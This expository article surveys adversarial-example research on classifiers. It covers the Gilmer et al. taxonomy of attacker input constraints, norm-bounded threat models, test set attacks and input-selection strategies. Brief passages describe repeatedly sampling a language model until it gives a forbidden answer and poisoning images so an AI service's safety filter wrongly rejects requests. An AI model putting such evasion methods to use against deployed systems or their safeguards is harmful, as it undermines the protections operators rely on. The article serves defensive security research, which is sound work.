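# What attackers may feed a machine learning system: input constraints from indistinguishable changes to unconstrained inputs

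## Adversarial examples and the rules under which defences were tested

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine learning model err, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels or a spam message misspelled to get past a filter. Attackers differ in what they can submit. The spam message must still advertise something, and a malicious program rewritten to evade a detector must still run. Conditions like these, which an input must meet for the attack to serve its purpose, are called input constraints. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by these constraints, from those who may make only changes that no human can detect to those who may submit anything. They argued that most research on defences had assumed the most tightly constrained attackers, and said they could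 find no convincing real case of one.

### Small changes that flip a label

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a picture as a row of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one brightness value per pixel (three if the picture is in colour). A picture with $n$ values is therefore a point $x$ in $n$-dimensional space, and the classifier $f$ assigns a label $f(x)$ to every point in that space, including the great majority that look like static to a person. Developers train the classifier on pictures whose labels they know. They define a loss $L(x, y)$, which is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ little probability, and adjust the model's internal weights until the average loss is low. They then measure accuracy on a test set of pictures from the same source that they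 kept out of training, which shows how well the model performs when nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors.

Before about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary errors that nobody paid much attention to the odd ones. As scores on several benchmarks approached human level, the remaining mistakes began to look strange. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every picture they tried. In one set, the network labelled pictures of quite different things "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and the altered pictures looked the same as the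 originals.

Random noise is far less effective than chosen distortions. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero with chosen distortions of about 0.06. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some with different training data, so the effect is hard to attribute to a quirk of one model. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used a similar search to evade classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published earlier in 2013, and treated evasion as a security problem from the outset.

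A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples work because many small changes add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and 150,000 values, the rise is 10.5, although each value has moved by less than one part in a hundred. Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. Their attack uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that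 direction at once. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, it caused a picture of a panda to be classified as a gibbon. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it gave a simple digit classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

The second figure allows changes of a quarter of the full brightness range, which are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that people can still read the digits easily. So even in 2014, "small" could mean "too small to change what the picture shows" rather than "too small to notice". Later papers often did not distinguish between these meanings.

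The meaning of the term has also changed. In the 2013 paper, an adversarial example was a picture with an imperceptible change. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) introduced a wider meaning, which Gilmer and colleagues adopted. Under it, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker supplies in order to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some other input. Goodfellow, who coined the term and contributed to both definitions, gives an example in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and an image model could label the picture only as "material". The photograph qualifies, even though no pixels were altered, because he had gone looking for a setting that would fool the model. He adds that an input is still an adversarial example if the attempt fails. Otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would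 be 100% by definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrower meaning, defining an adversarial example as a small, well-crafted change to a natural input.

### Measuring the size of a change

To limit an attacker to small changes, researchers need a number for the size of a change, and nearly all of them take it from the family of $\ell_p$ norms. Write the change as $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$, one entry for each pixel value. For $p$ of 1 or more the norm is

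$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three versions in wide use. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, the limit of the formula as $p$ grows, is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_0$ norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values changed, regardless of how much.

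Take a grey picture of three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and two ways of altering it:

| Change | New picture | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, +0.3, −0.4) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B: (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | about 0.17 | 0.1 |

A rule that lets the attacker change at most two pixels allows A and forbids B, while a rule that caps the $\ell_\infty$ norm at 0.1 allows B and forbids A. The choice of norm therefore determines which kinds of attack the test covers, even before anyone sets the limit $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner used the $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms largely because earlier work had, and did not think any of them matched human eyesight perfectly.

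A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose norm is at most $\epsilon$. The most common limit for small colour photographs is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, which allows all pixel values to change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

### Threat models

A limit on the size of the change is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Defenders need a threat model to know who they are defending against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that even researchers with no interest in security need one, because it specifies what would refute a claim that a model is robust. Without it, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture. If a defence is claimed to withstand $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an attack that fools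 it with a change measured in another norm is useful to know about but does not refute the claim. For the same reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, points out that attack success rates under different threat models are not directly comparable.

Attacks can be untargeted or targeted, depending on what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the model labels it as anything but a cat. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, such as "dog", and is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Which kind applies depends on the case. Someone trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building has to be mistaken for a person with access. Someone who writes malicious software wants a harmful program to be labelled harmless, and has no use for the opposite error.

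The attacker's assumed knowledge usually ranges from white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, to black-box access, meaning that the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results. Assumptions about what the attacker can do were very similar across the defence papers of the 2010s.

### The standard rules

Gilmer and colleagues found one set of rules in well over fifty papers on defences. Many of the papers never stated the rules outright, so they had to infer them from the tests. The test starts with a random draw from the data: a picture $x$ and its correct label $y$. The attacker has no say in which picture comes up. The attacker may then add any change $\delta$ whose norm is at most $\epsilon$, and looks for the one that raises the loss most:

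$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x + \delta,\, y).$$

This is the untargeted version. A targeted attacker would instead look for the change that makes the chosen wrong label most probable. The tester repeats the procedure over many pictures and works out how often the model errs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p(x,y)}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x+\delta_{adv}) \ne y\big)\big].$$

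The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model gets the altered picture wrong and 0 when it gets it right, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. If a model fails on 2,500 of 10,000 attacked test pictures, the estimate is 0.25. Most papers instead report the accuracy under attack, here 75%, and call it robust accuracy.

This is an average over random pictures, so it guarantees nothing about any particular one. Computing it exactly requires finding the worst possible $\delta$, which is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case. Researchers therefore run an approximate search and count the defence as successful on every picture where the search finds no working attack, so a weak search makes the defence look stronger than it is. By 2018 three papers, all co-written by Carlini, had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than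 first reported. Gilmer and colleagues describe one sign of a weak search, which they call hardness inversion. This occurs when a paper reports better accuracy against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, for example against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. The stronger attacker could always have copied the weaker one, so the search must have missed attacks that work.

Researchers still test defences under these rules despite these failures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveys the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every entry. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, it lists 98 defended models at the $8/255$ limit. The most robust of them classifies 75.28% of the attacked pictures correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates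 that people would get about 90% right, but the estimate comes from three people and assumes that they would have got right every attacked picture that the model got right. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the norm-bounded problem a toy but still consider it largely unsolved. Researchers continue to propose defences under the same limit, including those in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) in June and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) in November.

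A list of papers on adversarial examples that Carlini kept until September 2025 had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, and Waseda's continuation of the list had added another 2,806 by September 2026. Both figures overstate the size of the literature, because the lists include attacks on language models and on training data, and an automatic filter picks the newer entries.

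### What the 2018 authors objected to

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the reason many papers gave for using these rules, though they did not dispute that a shared test with a clear score had made it easy for researchers to build on one another's work. One defence paper they quote called small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications", and others used similar language. Because a claim about security is a claim about some attacker and some system, they looked for both. The papers mentioned real-world examples only occasionally and almost never discussed them at length. Gilmer and colleagues also knew of no applied work under the standard rules that set out to secure a real system and worked out who might attack it and how.

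The objection does not apply to the older research on spam filters, malicious software and network intrusion, where the attackers were real and the researchers had often described them with some care. It also does not apply to studies of small perturbations for reasons other than security, such as the 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, had helped to establish the norm-bounded test four years earlier, and he continued to regard it as a good tool for basic research but a poor model of real attacks.

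Whether a matching attacker exists also matters in practice, because a defence lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model, so it makes about thirteen times as many errors. Part of this gap comes from comparing different network designs. Across all the defended models, accuracy averages 12.0 percentage points below the best undefended model, but 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Even 7.6 points is a lot of accuracy to lose for protection against an attacker nobody can name.

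Gilmer and colleagues therefore asked anyone who claims a security purpose to define what counts as an adversarial example in their case and to justify the definition with at least one real system. They asked researchers who study small perturbations for other reasons to state those reasons instead.

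## The five kinds of attacker input

Defining an adversarial example for a real system means saying which inputs its attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues describe five possibilities. They differ in whether the attacker must start from an input someone else chose, and in how the finished input must appear and to whom.

### Definitions

In two of the classes, the attacker must modify a starting input drawn at random from the ordinary data. An indistinguishable perturbation is a change to that input that no human can detect. Gilmer and colleagues chose the word "indistinguishable" because it stresses the comparison with the starting input. They also allow a graded version, in which an observer notices the change with some probability, since some attackers benefit from being harder to notice but don't need to go unnoticed. A content-preserving perturbation is any change, however obvious,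 that keeps the input's specific content. If the starting input is a picture of a particular person, the result must still clearly show that person.

In the other three classes, the attacker can start from any input. A non-suspicious input is anything a human would take for a real input. A content-constrained input is anything that carries a required payload, such as an advertisement, working malicious code or a picture of any cat. An unconstrained input can be anything.

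Gilmer and colleagues give these definitions in words, but each can be written as a set of permitted inputs. Here $x_0$ is the starting input, $x$ is the input the attacker submits, and $X$ is the set of all inputs the system can take.

| Class | Starting input | Permitted inputs | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Received | $I(x_0)$: every $x$ that no person can tell from $x_0$ | A person comparing $x$ with $x_0$ |
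| Content-preserving perturbation | Received | $P(x_0)$: every $x$ that keeps the specific content of $x_0$ | Whoever must recognise that content |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | $N$: every $x$ that a person would take for a real input | A person who sees only $x$ |
| Content-constrained input | Free | $C$: every $x$ that carries the payload | The payload's recipient, human or machine |
| Unconstrained input | Free | $X$: everything | Nobody |

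Content-constrained inputs are the easiest class to omit from a summary by mistake, because the name sounds like "content-preserving". Without them, the other four classes don't cover spam or malware. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog summary of the paper, includes all five classes but calls content-preserving changes a "content constraint" and content-constrained inputs a "functional content constraint".

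The two content classes differ partly in how specific the payload is. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match needs that match to come through, while a troll who wants to post something objectionable can use any objectionable picture. Earlier research on spam similarly distinguished spammers who want any message delivered from those with a particular message to deliver. If the payload becomes specific enough, $C$ shrinks until it is close to $P(x_0)$, and the main remaining difference is whether the attacker can replace a difficult starting input with an easier one.

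### One photograph in all five classes

Suppose the starting input is a photograph of Marie Curie in her laboratory, and a content-constrained attacker's payload requires the picture to show a person. The table below lists seven pictures and the classes that permit each. An unconstrained attacker could submit any of them.

| Picture | Indistinguishable | Content-preserving | Non-suspicious | Content-constrained |
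|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph with pixel changes too small to see | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The photograph with a light sepia tint | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The photograph in bright green, with thick black lines across the background | no | yes | no | yes |
| An ordinary photograph of another chemist | no | no | yes | yes |
| An ordinary photograph of an empty laboratory | no | no | yes | no |
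| A stranger's face repeated forty times on a chequered pattern | no | no | no | yes |
| Random static | no | no | no | no |

It is tempting to read the five classes as a scale from strict to loose, but only the two ends are fixed. The green photograph keeps its content and looks very odd. The empty laboratory looks perfectly ordinary and carries no payload. Neither of these attackers can do everything the other can, so it makes no sense to ask which of them is more constrained. In this example the classes relate as follows:

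$$I(x_0)\subseteq P(x_0)\subseteq C\subseteq X, \qquad I(x_0)\subseteq N\subseteq X.$$

Mathematicians call this a partial order: some pairs rank and others do not. $N$ does not rank against $P(x_0)$ or against $C$.

Two of these relations depend on the example. $P(x_0)$ lies inside $C$ only because a picture of Curie is a picture of a person. If the payload were an advertisement for watches, no faithful copy of the photograph would contain it. And $I(x_0)$ lies inside $N$ only if the starting input looks ordinary. A random draw usually does, but a badly lit or damaged photograph might make people suspicious even if nobody has altered it.

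The ordering matters because a system that withstands everything in $N$ also withstands every invisible change to an ordinary input. The reverse does not hold, and the gap can be very large. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained an image generator to produce handwritten digits from scratch and searched for ones that a classifier got wrong. One of the classifiers they attacked had a mathematical certificate that no change within a norm bound of 0.1 could succeed on more than 5.8% of digits. They generated 1,000 misclassified images for each digit and showed every image to five people. For 88.8% of the images, the majority recognised the intended digit. Song and colleagues point out that this does not break the defence, because the certificate covered changes to existing digits and they had generated new ones.

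An attacker can also face two conditions at once. The sepia photograph belongs to a combination that has no name in the scheme, in which the change is visible next to the original but the result looks ordinary. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) study this kind of attack in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* and call its products "distinguishable yet non-suspicious". *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) covers a different combination, found in attacks on things like programs, where the attacker must produce a real object and not just a row of numbers. The altered program must keep its malicious function and also look to an analyst like a genuine example of its type, so the attacker has to stay inside both $C$ and $N$.

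*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise draws its threat models as overlapping regions. Norm-bounded changes and small spatial changes, such as slight shifts of the image, fall almost entirely within the region of changes that people cannot see. Patches, which cover part of a picture, may be plainly visible without altering what the picture shows, so they fall partly outside that region.

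### What "unrestricted" means in later papers

The word "unrestricted" has caused confusion because most papers that use it drop only the norm bound. Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any picture that looks realistic to people and that the classifier labels differently from them. Such a picture is a non-suspicious input that must also meet a content requirement. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) uses the same term but allows any picture with a recognisable class, realistic or not, so its inputs are content-constrained.

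In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with a prize for a model that never confidently mistakes a bird for a bicycle, or the reverse. They describe their attackers as "unconstrained", but these attackers too face a content constraint, and it is quite demanding. A picture counts only if a panel of human judges unanimously calls it a bird or unanimously calls it a bicycle, which rules out random static.

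The narrowest use is in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this literature and criticizes its imprecision. Its definition covers only changes to an existing picture. People must still give the altered picture the same label, and must not see it as altered. *SCOOTER* calls the second condition imperceptibility, but its experiment did not ask anyone to compare a picture with its original. Each participant saw 50 real and 50 altered pictures one at a time and rated them from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". An attack passed if the average ratings for real and altered pictures were within 0.2 of each other. This measures whether a picture looks ordinary by itself, which is the non-suspicious condition.

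Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on 346 people, and none produced images that passed as natural, not even the three that used modern image generators. They attacked a model trained to withstand small norm-bounded changes, which pushes attackers toward larger ones, so the images might have looked more natural against an undefended model. The result is still a reason not to accept without evidence that a paper's images look natural, since many earlier papers had not asked anyone. Even the real photographs were not entirely convincing, averaging only 0.92 in the first experiment.

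### Who is looking

Someone has to judge whether an input "keeps its content" or "looks ordinary", and that person may be on the attacker's side, neutral or opposed. People watching a pirated fight are accomplices. They know what they are watching and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. When somebody posts an intimate picture to harass the person in it, the people who come across it neither help the attacker nor try to stop him, and the picture only has to be recognisable to them. Security guards at an entrance with face recognition are opponents, so a disguise has to get past them as well as the camera.

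If there are no guards, the same attacker becomes unconstrained and could hold up anything that fools the camera. Hiring a guard can therefore move a system from one class to another without any change to its model. Similarly, an attacker who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant needs the audio to sound innocent only if someone is in the room to hear it. Even then, disguising the audio achieves little if the device confirms each command aloud, because the listener finds out anyway.

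Software, rather than a person, sometimes checks whether an input meets the constraints. *The Attack Generator* (2019), a rival classification, separates changes that a human observer cannot detect from changes that detection software cannot detect, and an attacker might need either. If the input is a malicious program, the computer that runs it may do the checking. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* describes automated tests that run the original and altered programs on the same test input and check that they produce exactly the same output.

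Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, tried to cover all five classes with a single formula. They borrow the idea of a distinguisher from cryptography: a function $D$ that tries to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for harmless ones. Their distinguisher has the abilities of a human or of a detection system that humans have built. The attacker's ideal is that $D$ does no better than chance:

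$$\big|\Pr[D(x)=1 \mid x \text{ adversarial}]-\Pr[D(x)=1 \mid x \text{ harmless}]\big| = 0.$$

This suits attackers who must go unnoticed. It suits the two content classes less well, because those attackers often don't need to. A spam recipient can usually see that the message is spam, and viewers of a pirated match know that it is pirated, but neither attack has failed. In these cases the judge has to decide whether the content arrived rather than whether the input is adversarial.

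Considering who will see the input can also show that an attacker has more freedom than a paper allows. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) considers an attacker who puts altered pictures on public websites. People download them and include them in requests to an AI service, whose safety filter wrongly rejects the requests as unsafe. The paper lists imperceptibility as a critical constraint on the attacker and enforces it with a small $\ell_\infty$ bound. But this attacker chooses which pictures to alter, and the people who download them have no originals to compare them with. The pictures have to look ordinary and be worth downloading. Invisible changes can achieve this, but the scenario seems to fit the non-suspicious class better.

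### Physical feasibility

An attacker who has to print a sign, wear a disguise or play a sound through a loudspeaker cannot produce every input the rules permit. Gilmer and colleagues call such limits "somewhat orthogonal" to the five classes, meaning that the limits are more or less independent of which class applies. If $F$ is the set of inputs the attacker can physically produce, the attacker chooses from the overlap of $F$ and the inputs that the class allows.

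A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face is an example of an attacker with unconstrained input. Nobody is watching, so the object in front of the camera need not look like anything in particular. The thief must still build something the camera can see, but this difficulty is not an input constraint. Counting it as one would group the thief with attackers who must satisfy an observer, and a defender might then prepare for the wrong things.

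A related mistake is to treat a person's own face as the starting input and their makeup or mask as a perturbation of it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if the defender saw the face before the disguise went on. Otherwise nobody compares the two faces, so the disguise can change the face by any amount, and the result only has to look like a real face.

The older literature handled all these limits together. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, defines a set of possible modifications $\Phi$ whose contents depend on the application. For malware, $\Phi$ might allow the attacker to add instructions but never remove them. For a physical object in a photograph, it might fix the background pixels at their original values, because the attacker can paint the object but not the room behind it. $\Phi$ can express any of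 the five classes when there is a starting input, but it does not separate limits that come from the attacker's tools from limits that come from an observer. Better tools can remove the first kind of limit, but they do not change what an observer will tolerate.

### When a set of rules is worth studying

Combining an input class with physical limits, a goal and a level of knowledge gives many possible rule sets, and Gilmer and colleagues do not expect all of them to match a real attacker. They ask that security research have a motivating case, which may be a hypothetical future threat, but they prefer cases that resemble the real world. They admit that their own cases are sketches and that they do not fully understand the systems involved, and they describe this sort of rough analysis as the bare minimum.

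The examples of indistinguishable perturbations do not show that attackers are restricted to them. In many, the attacker would benefit from subtlety, perhaps because it allows deniability or delays discovery. But if no invisible change worked, the attacker could make a visible one or pick a different starting input. A convincing case has to show that the constraint is binding, meaning that the attacker cannot drop it or reach the same goal by an easier route. A preference for going unnoticed is not enough, since almost any attacker would have one if there were no downside.

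They also want rules under which no attack or defence is both practical and always successful. If an attacker may submit anything and succeeds whenever the model's answer is something other than "cat", the attacker can win by sending a picture of a dog. A filter that rejects every message stops all spam, but nobody would use it. Brown and colleagues designed their contest to avoid both outcomes. A model may decline to answer, so it does not have to guess at strange pictures, but it may decline on at most 20% of a set of ordinary ones. A model counts as broken after a single confident error, and the main prize goes to the first model that remains unbroken for 90 days.

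A contest can have balanced rules without modeling a real attacker. No known attacker profits from making a model mistake a bird for a bicycle, and Brown and colleagues wanted models to avoid confident mistakes in general, including accidental ones. Goodfellow co-wrote the contest proposal two months after co-writing a paper in which he and his colleagues asked for motivating cases. The two positions are compatible as long as no one claims that the contest secures a particular system.

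Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that constraints have a use besides describing real attackers. Limiting the size of a change makes comparisons between defences informative, so on this view a constraint can be useful in research even if no attacker faces it.

Checking whether an input belongs to one of the five classes is also much harder than checking a norm bound. A computer can measure the size of a change immediately, and a picture very close to a labelled one can keep that label without a person checking it. Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious function can decide whether a change preserves content, and they call for better substitutes. Until those exist, people have to judge the pictures. Song and colleagues paid five people to label each picture, and Brown and colleagues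 planned to let defenders appeal the judges' verdicts.

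## Whether the attacker is handed an input or chooses one

Under the standard rules, the attacker starts with a random picture and may change it only by a limited amount. Researchers have argued mostly about that limit, but whether the attacker can choose the picture matters just as much, because an attacker who can drop a difficult picture and try another may need only a tiny change, or no change at all.

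### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues call the version with no change the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on a share $e$ of such inputs and the attacker makes $n$ independent tries, all of them fail with probability $(1-e)^n$. At least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

If the error rate $e$ is 5%, an attacker has a 51% chance of finding at least one error in 14 tries and a 90% chance in 45. The first success takes $1/e = 20$ tries on average. The same arithmetic applies to sampling a language model's answers until it gives a forbidden one.

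A defence that raises ordinary test error therefore helps this attacker. The error rates below come from Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, and the success rates follow from the formula.

| Model | Error on ordinary pictures | Success within 14 tries | Success within 45 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best undefended model | 0.5% | 7% | 20% |
| Undefended networks of the same or similar design as the defended ones | about 5% | 51% | 90% |
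| Average defended model | 12.5% | 85% | over 99% |

Gilmer and colleagues found that every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to the test set attack, since none had a test error of zero. They list eleven papers whose defences increased test error.

In the formula, $e$ must be the rate of the error the attacker wants, measured on the kind of input the attacker has. Designers of spam filters consider blocking an important message worse than letting an advertisement through, and they tune the filter accordingly. A spammer may then face an $e$ much higher than the filter's overall error rate. The number of tries an attacker gets also depends on the system, because a site that bans users after one forbidden upload allows very few.

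The standard measure counts a picture that the model gets wrong without any change as a success for the attacker. But it averages over pictures, as if the attacker had to accept whichever one came up. The most robust CIFAR-10 model withstands attack on 75.28% of pictures. An attacker who could try ten random pictures would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one on which it fails.

Some recent work doesn't count ordinary errors. *OASIS* (2026), which attacks text classifiers, skips any input that the model already gets wrong, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines an adversarial example as starting from a correctly classified input. Excluding these errors makes sense when measuring what an attack method adds, because the model would make them anyway, but it also means the evaluation can't measure the test set attack. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) also counts only inputs that the undefended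 model gets right, but it scores the defended system on those same inputs, so any new mistakes that the defence introduces count against the defence.

People carry out something like the test set attack for fun. "Not Hotdog" is a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog, and it is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for the app's hashtag and found many users who had fooled it, presumably without any expertise in machine learning. They used photographs of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. People tend to post their successes, so the tweets don't show how many tries each one took. They do show that people who can photograph anything have no reason to start from a random picture and adjust its pixels.

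### Picking the easiest input

An attacker who is willing to make changes also gains from choosing the input, because some inputs are much easier to attack than others. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, took 19,025 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that seven models all classified correctly. When they applied ordinary noise and contrast changes, not designed to fool any model, about half of the photographs changed label on at least one model. Attacks that started from these fragile photographs and succeeded against one model were also far more likely to fool the others. The rate at which attacks carried over between models differed by up to 12.5% even between random samples of 1,000 photographs, so a published attack rate depends partly on which photographs the researchers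 drew.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) measures what an attacker gains by exploiting these differences. The attacker has a pool of pictures and wants a certain number of successes with as few queries as possible. They have black-box access to the target model, including its confidence scores, and a few models of their own for the same task.

The attacker first alters every picture to fool the local models, which uses no queries, and ranks the pictures by how many of those models each one fools and how few steps that took. The attacker then submits each altered picture once, starting with the easiest. If too few succeed, the attacker uses the scores from those queries to find the remaining pictures that came closest, and concentrates on them. For comparison, a second attacker takes the pictures in random order and works on each one until the attack succeeds or reaches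 a query limit.

| Target model and goal | Queries, easiest first | Queries, random order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small changes: 10 successes from 1,000 pictures | 20.4 | 24,054 |
| Same model: 100 successes from 1,000 pictures | 826 | 251,917 |
| Ordinary ImageNet model, targeted attack: 1 success from 100 pictures | 28 | 15,046 |
| Same model: 10 successes from 100 pictures | 78,844 | 285,855 |

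The first row overstates the benefit of ranking. When Suya and colleagues submitted each altered picture once, in random order, they needed about 101 queries for ten successes. Most of the saving therefore comes from giving up on difficult pictures after one try, and ranking cuts the remaining queries by about four fifths. Both methods require a choice of pictures, so neither helps an attacker who has been handed only one.

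Ranking can also increase the number of queries an attacker needs. On ImageNet, an attacker who ranked unaltered photographs by the target's scores alone needed 32,490 queries for the first success, compared with 22,178 in random order. Suya and colleagues suspect that these scores are uninformative because the model fits natural photographs too closely.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can predict quite well how difficult an input will be to attack. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, studied attacks that make a pedestrian detector miss a person in a street scene. Their estimate of difficulty is the margin by which the detector's confidence exceeds its threshold, divided by how fast that margin shrinks when the picture changes in the most damaging direction, with a correction for curvature. The rank correlation between this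 estimate and the number of steps the attack needed was 0.975 and 0.922 on two datasets for one attack method, and 0.607 and 0.701 for another. Xu and colleagues used the estimate to give difficult pictures more computing time. An attacker free to choose the picture would instead use it to select the easy ones.

### Whether the number of errors matters

Gilmer and colleagues concluded from the test set attack that if nobody knows what the attacker wants or can do, a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper gives his view in a separate subsection.

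He argued that the volume of input space that errors occupy is usually irrelevant. In ordinary use, it matters how often the model meets an input it gets wrong, but in security it matters more whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. His example is the one-step attack from 2014, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, producing a single point for any given picture and $\epsilon$. Together these points have zero volume, so nobody would ever hit one by chance, but most undefended models get them wrong and an attacker can compute one immediately.

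In his keynote lecture of the same year, Goodfellow said that, between two models with the same volume of errors, a defender should prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong and whose mistakes are harder to find and less valuable to an attacker. The model should also be harder to copy by probing, and mistakes found in related models should carry over to it less. He would also prefer a model with some randomness, because an attacker who finds one input that fools a model without it can keep sending that input. At an error rate of 5%, the attacker needs about 20 tries to find such an input and then succeeds every time until the defender notices.

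A result on an artificial dataset gives some support to both sides. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million. A test set attacker would need roughly 70 million tries for an even chance of finding an error in such a model. So very rare errors can be easy to find, as Goodfellow says. But the same work proved that, on this dataset, any test error means that typical inputs have mistakes close by, and that a defender can make the model substantially more robust in the $\ell_2$ norm only by reducing test error. Nobody had shown such a tight link for real photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues for a related link in real photographs, and reports that even models trained on noisy pictures had many errors around most images in the CIFAR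 test set.

The disagreement seems to be about how the attacker searches. The error rate determines the chance of success for an attacker who can only try ordinary inputs, but it is a much weaker guide when the attacker can compute where the errors are.

### The 7.1% trade-off

Goodfellow advised choosing a model for the mixture of ordinary and hostile inputs it will receive. Assuming that there are no attackers is too optimistic in most cases, and assuming that every input comes from one is too pessimistic.

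Suppose attackers send a share $q$ of the inputs. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the accuracy of the undefended and defended models on ordinary inputs, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ their accuracy under attack. Each model's overall accuracy is $(1-q)C + qR$. If the defence lowers ordinary accuracy and raises accuracy under attack, it pays off when

$$q > \frac{C_0-C_1}{(C_0-C_1)+(R_1-R_0)}.$$

The worked example came from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). The paper's defence trains a model to give similar scores to a picture and an attacked version of it. On ImageNet, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. A plot of the trade-off showed that the defence was worth having only if attackers sent at least 7.1% of the inputs. A third model, whose accuracy on unattacked inputs was between that of the other two, was not the best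 choice whatever share of inputs came from attackers.

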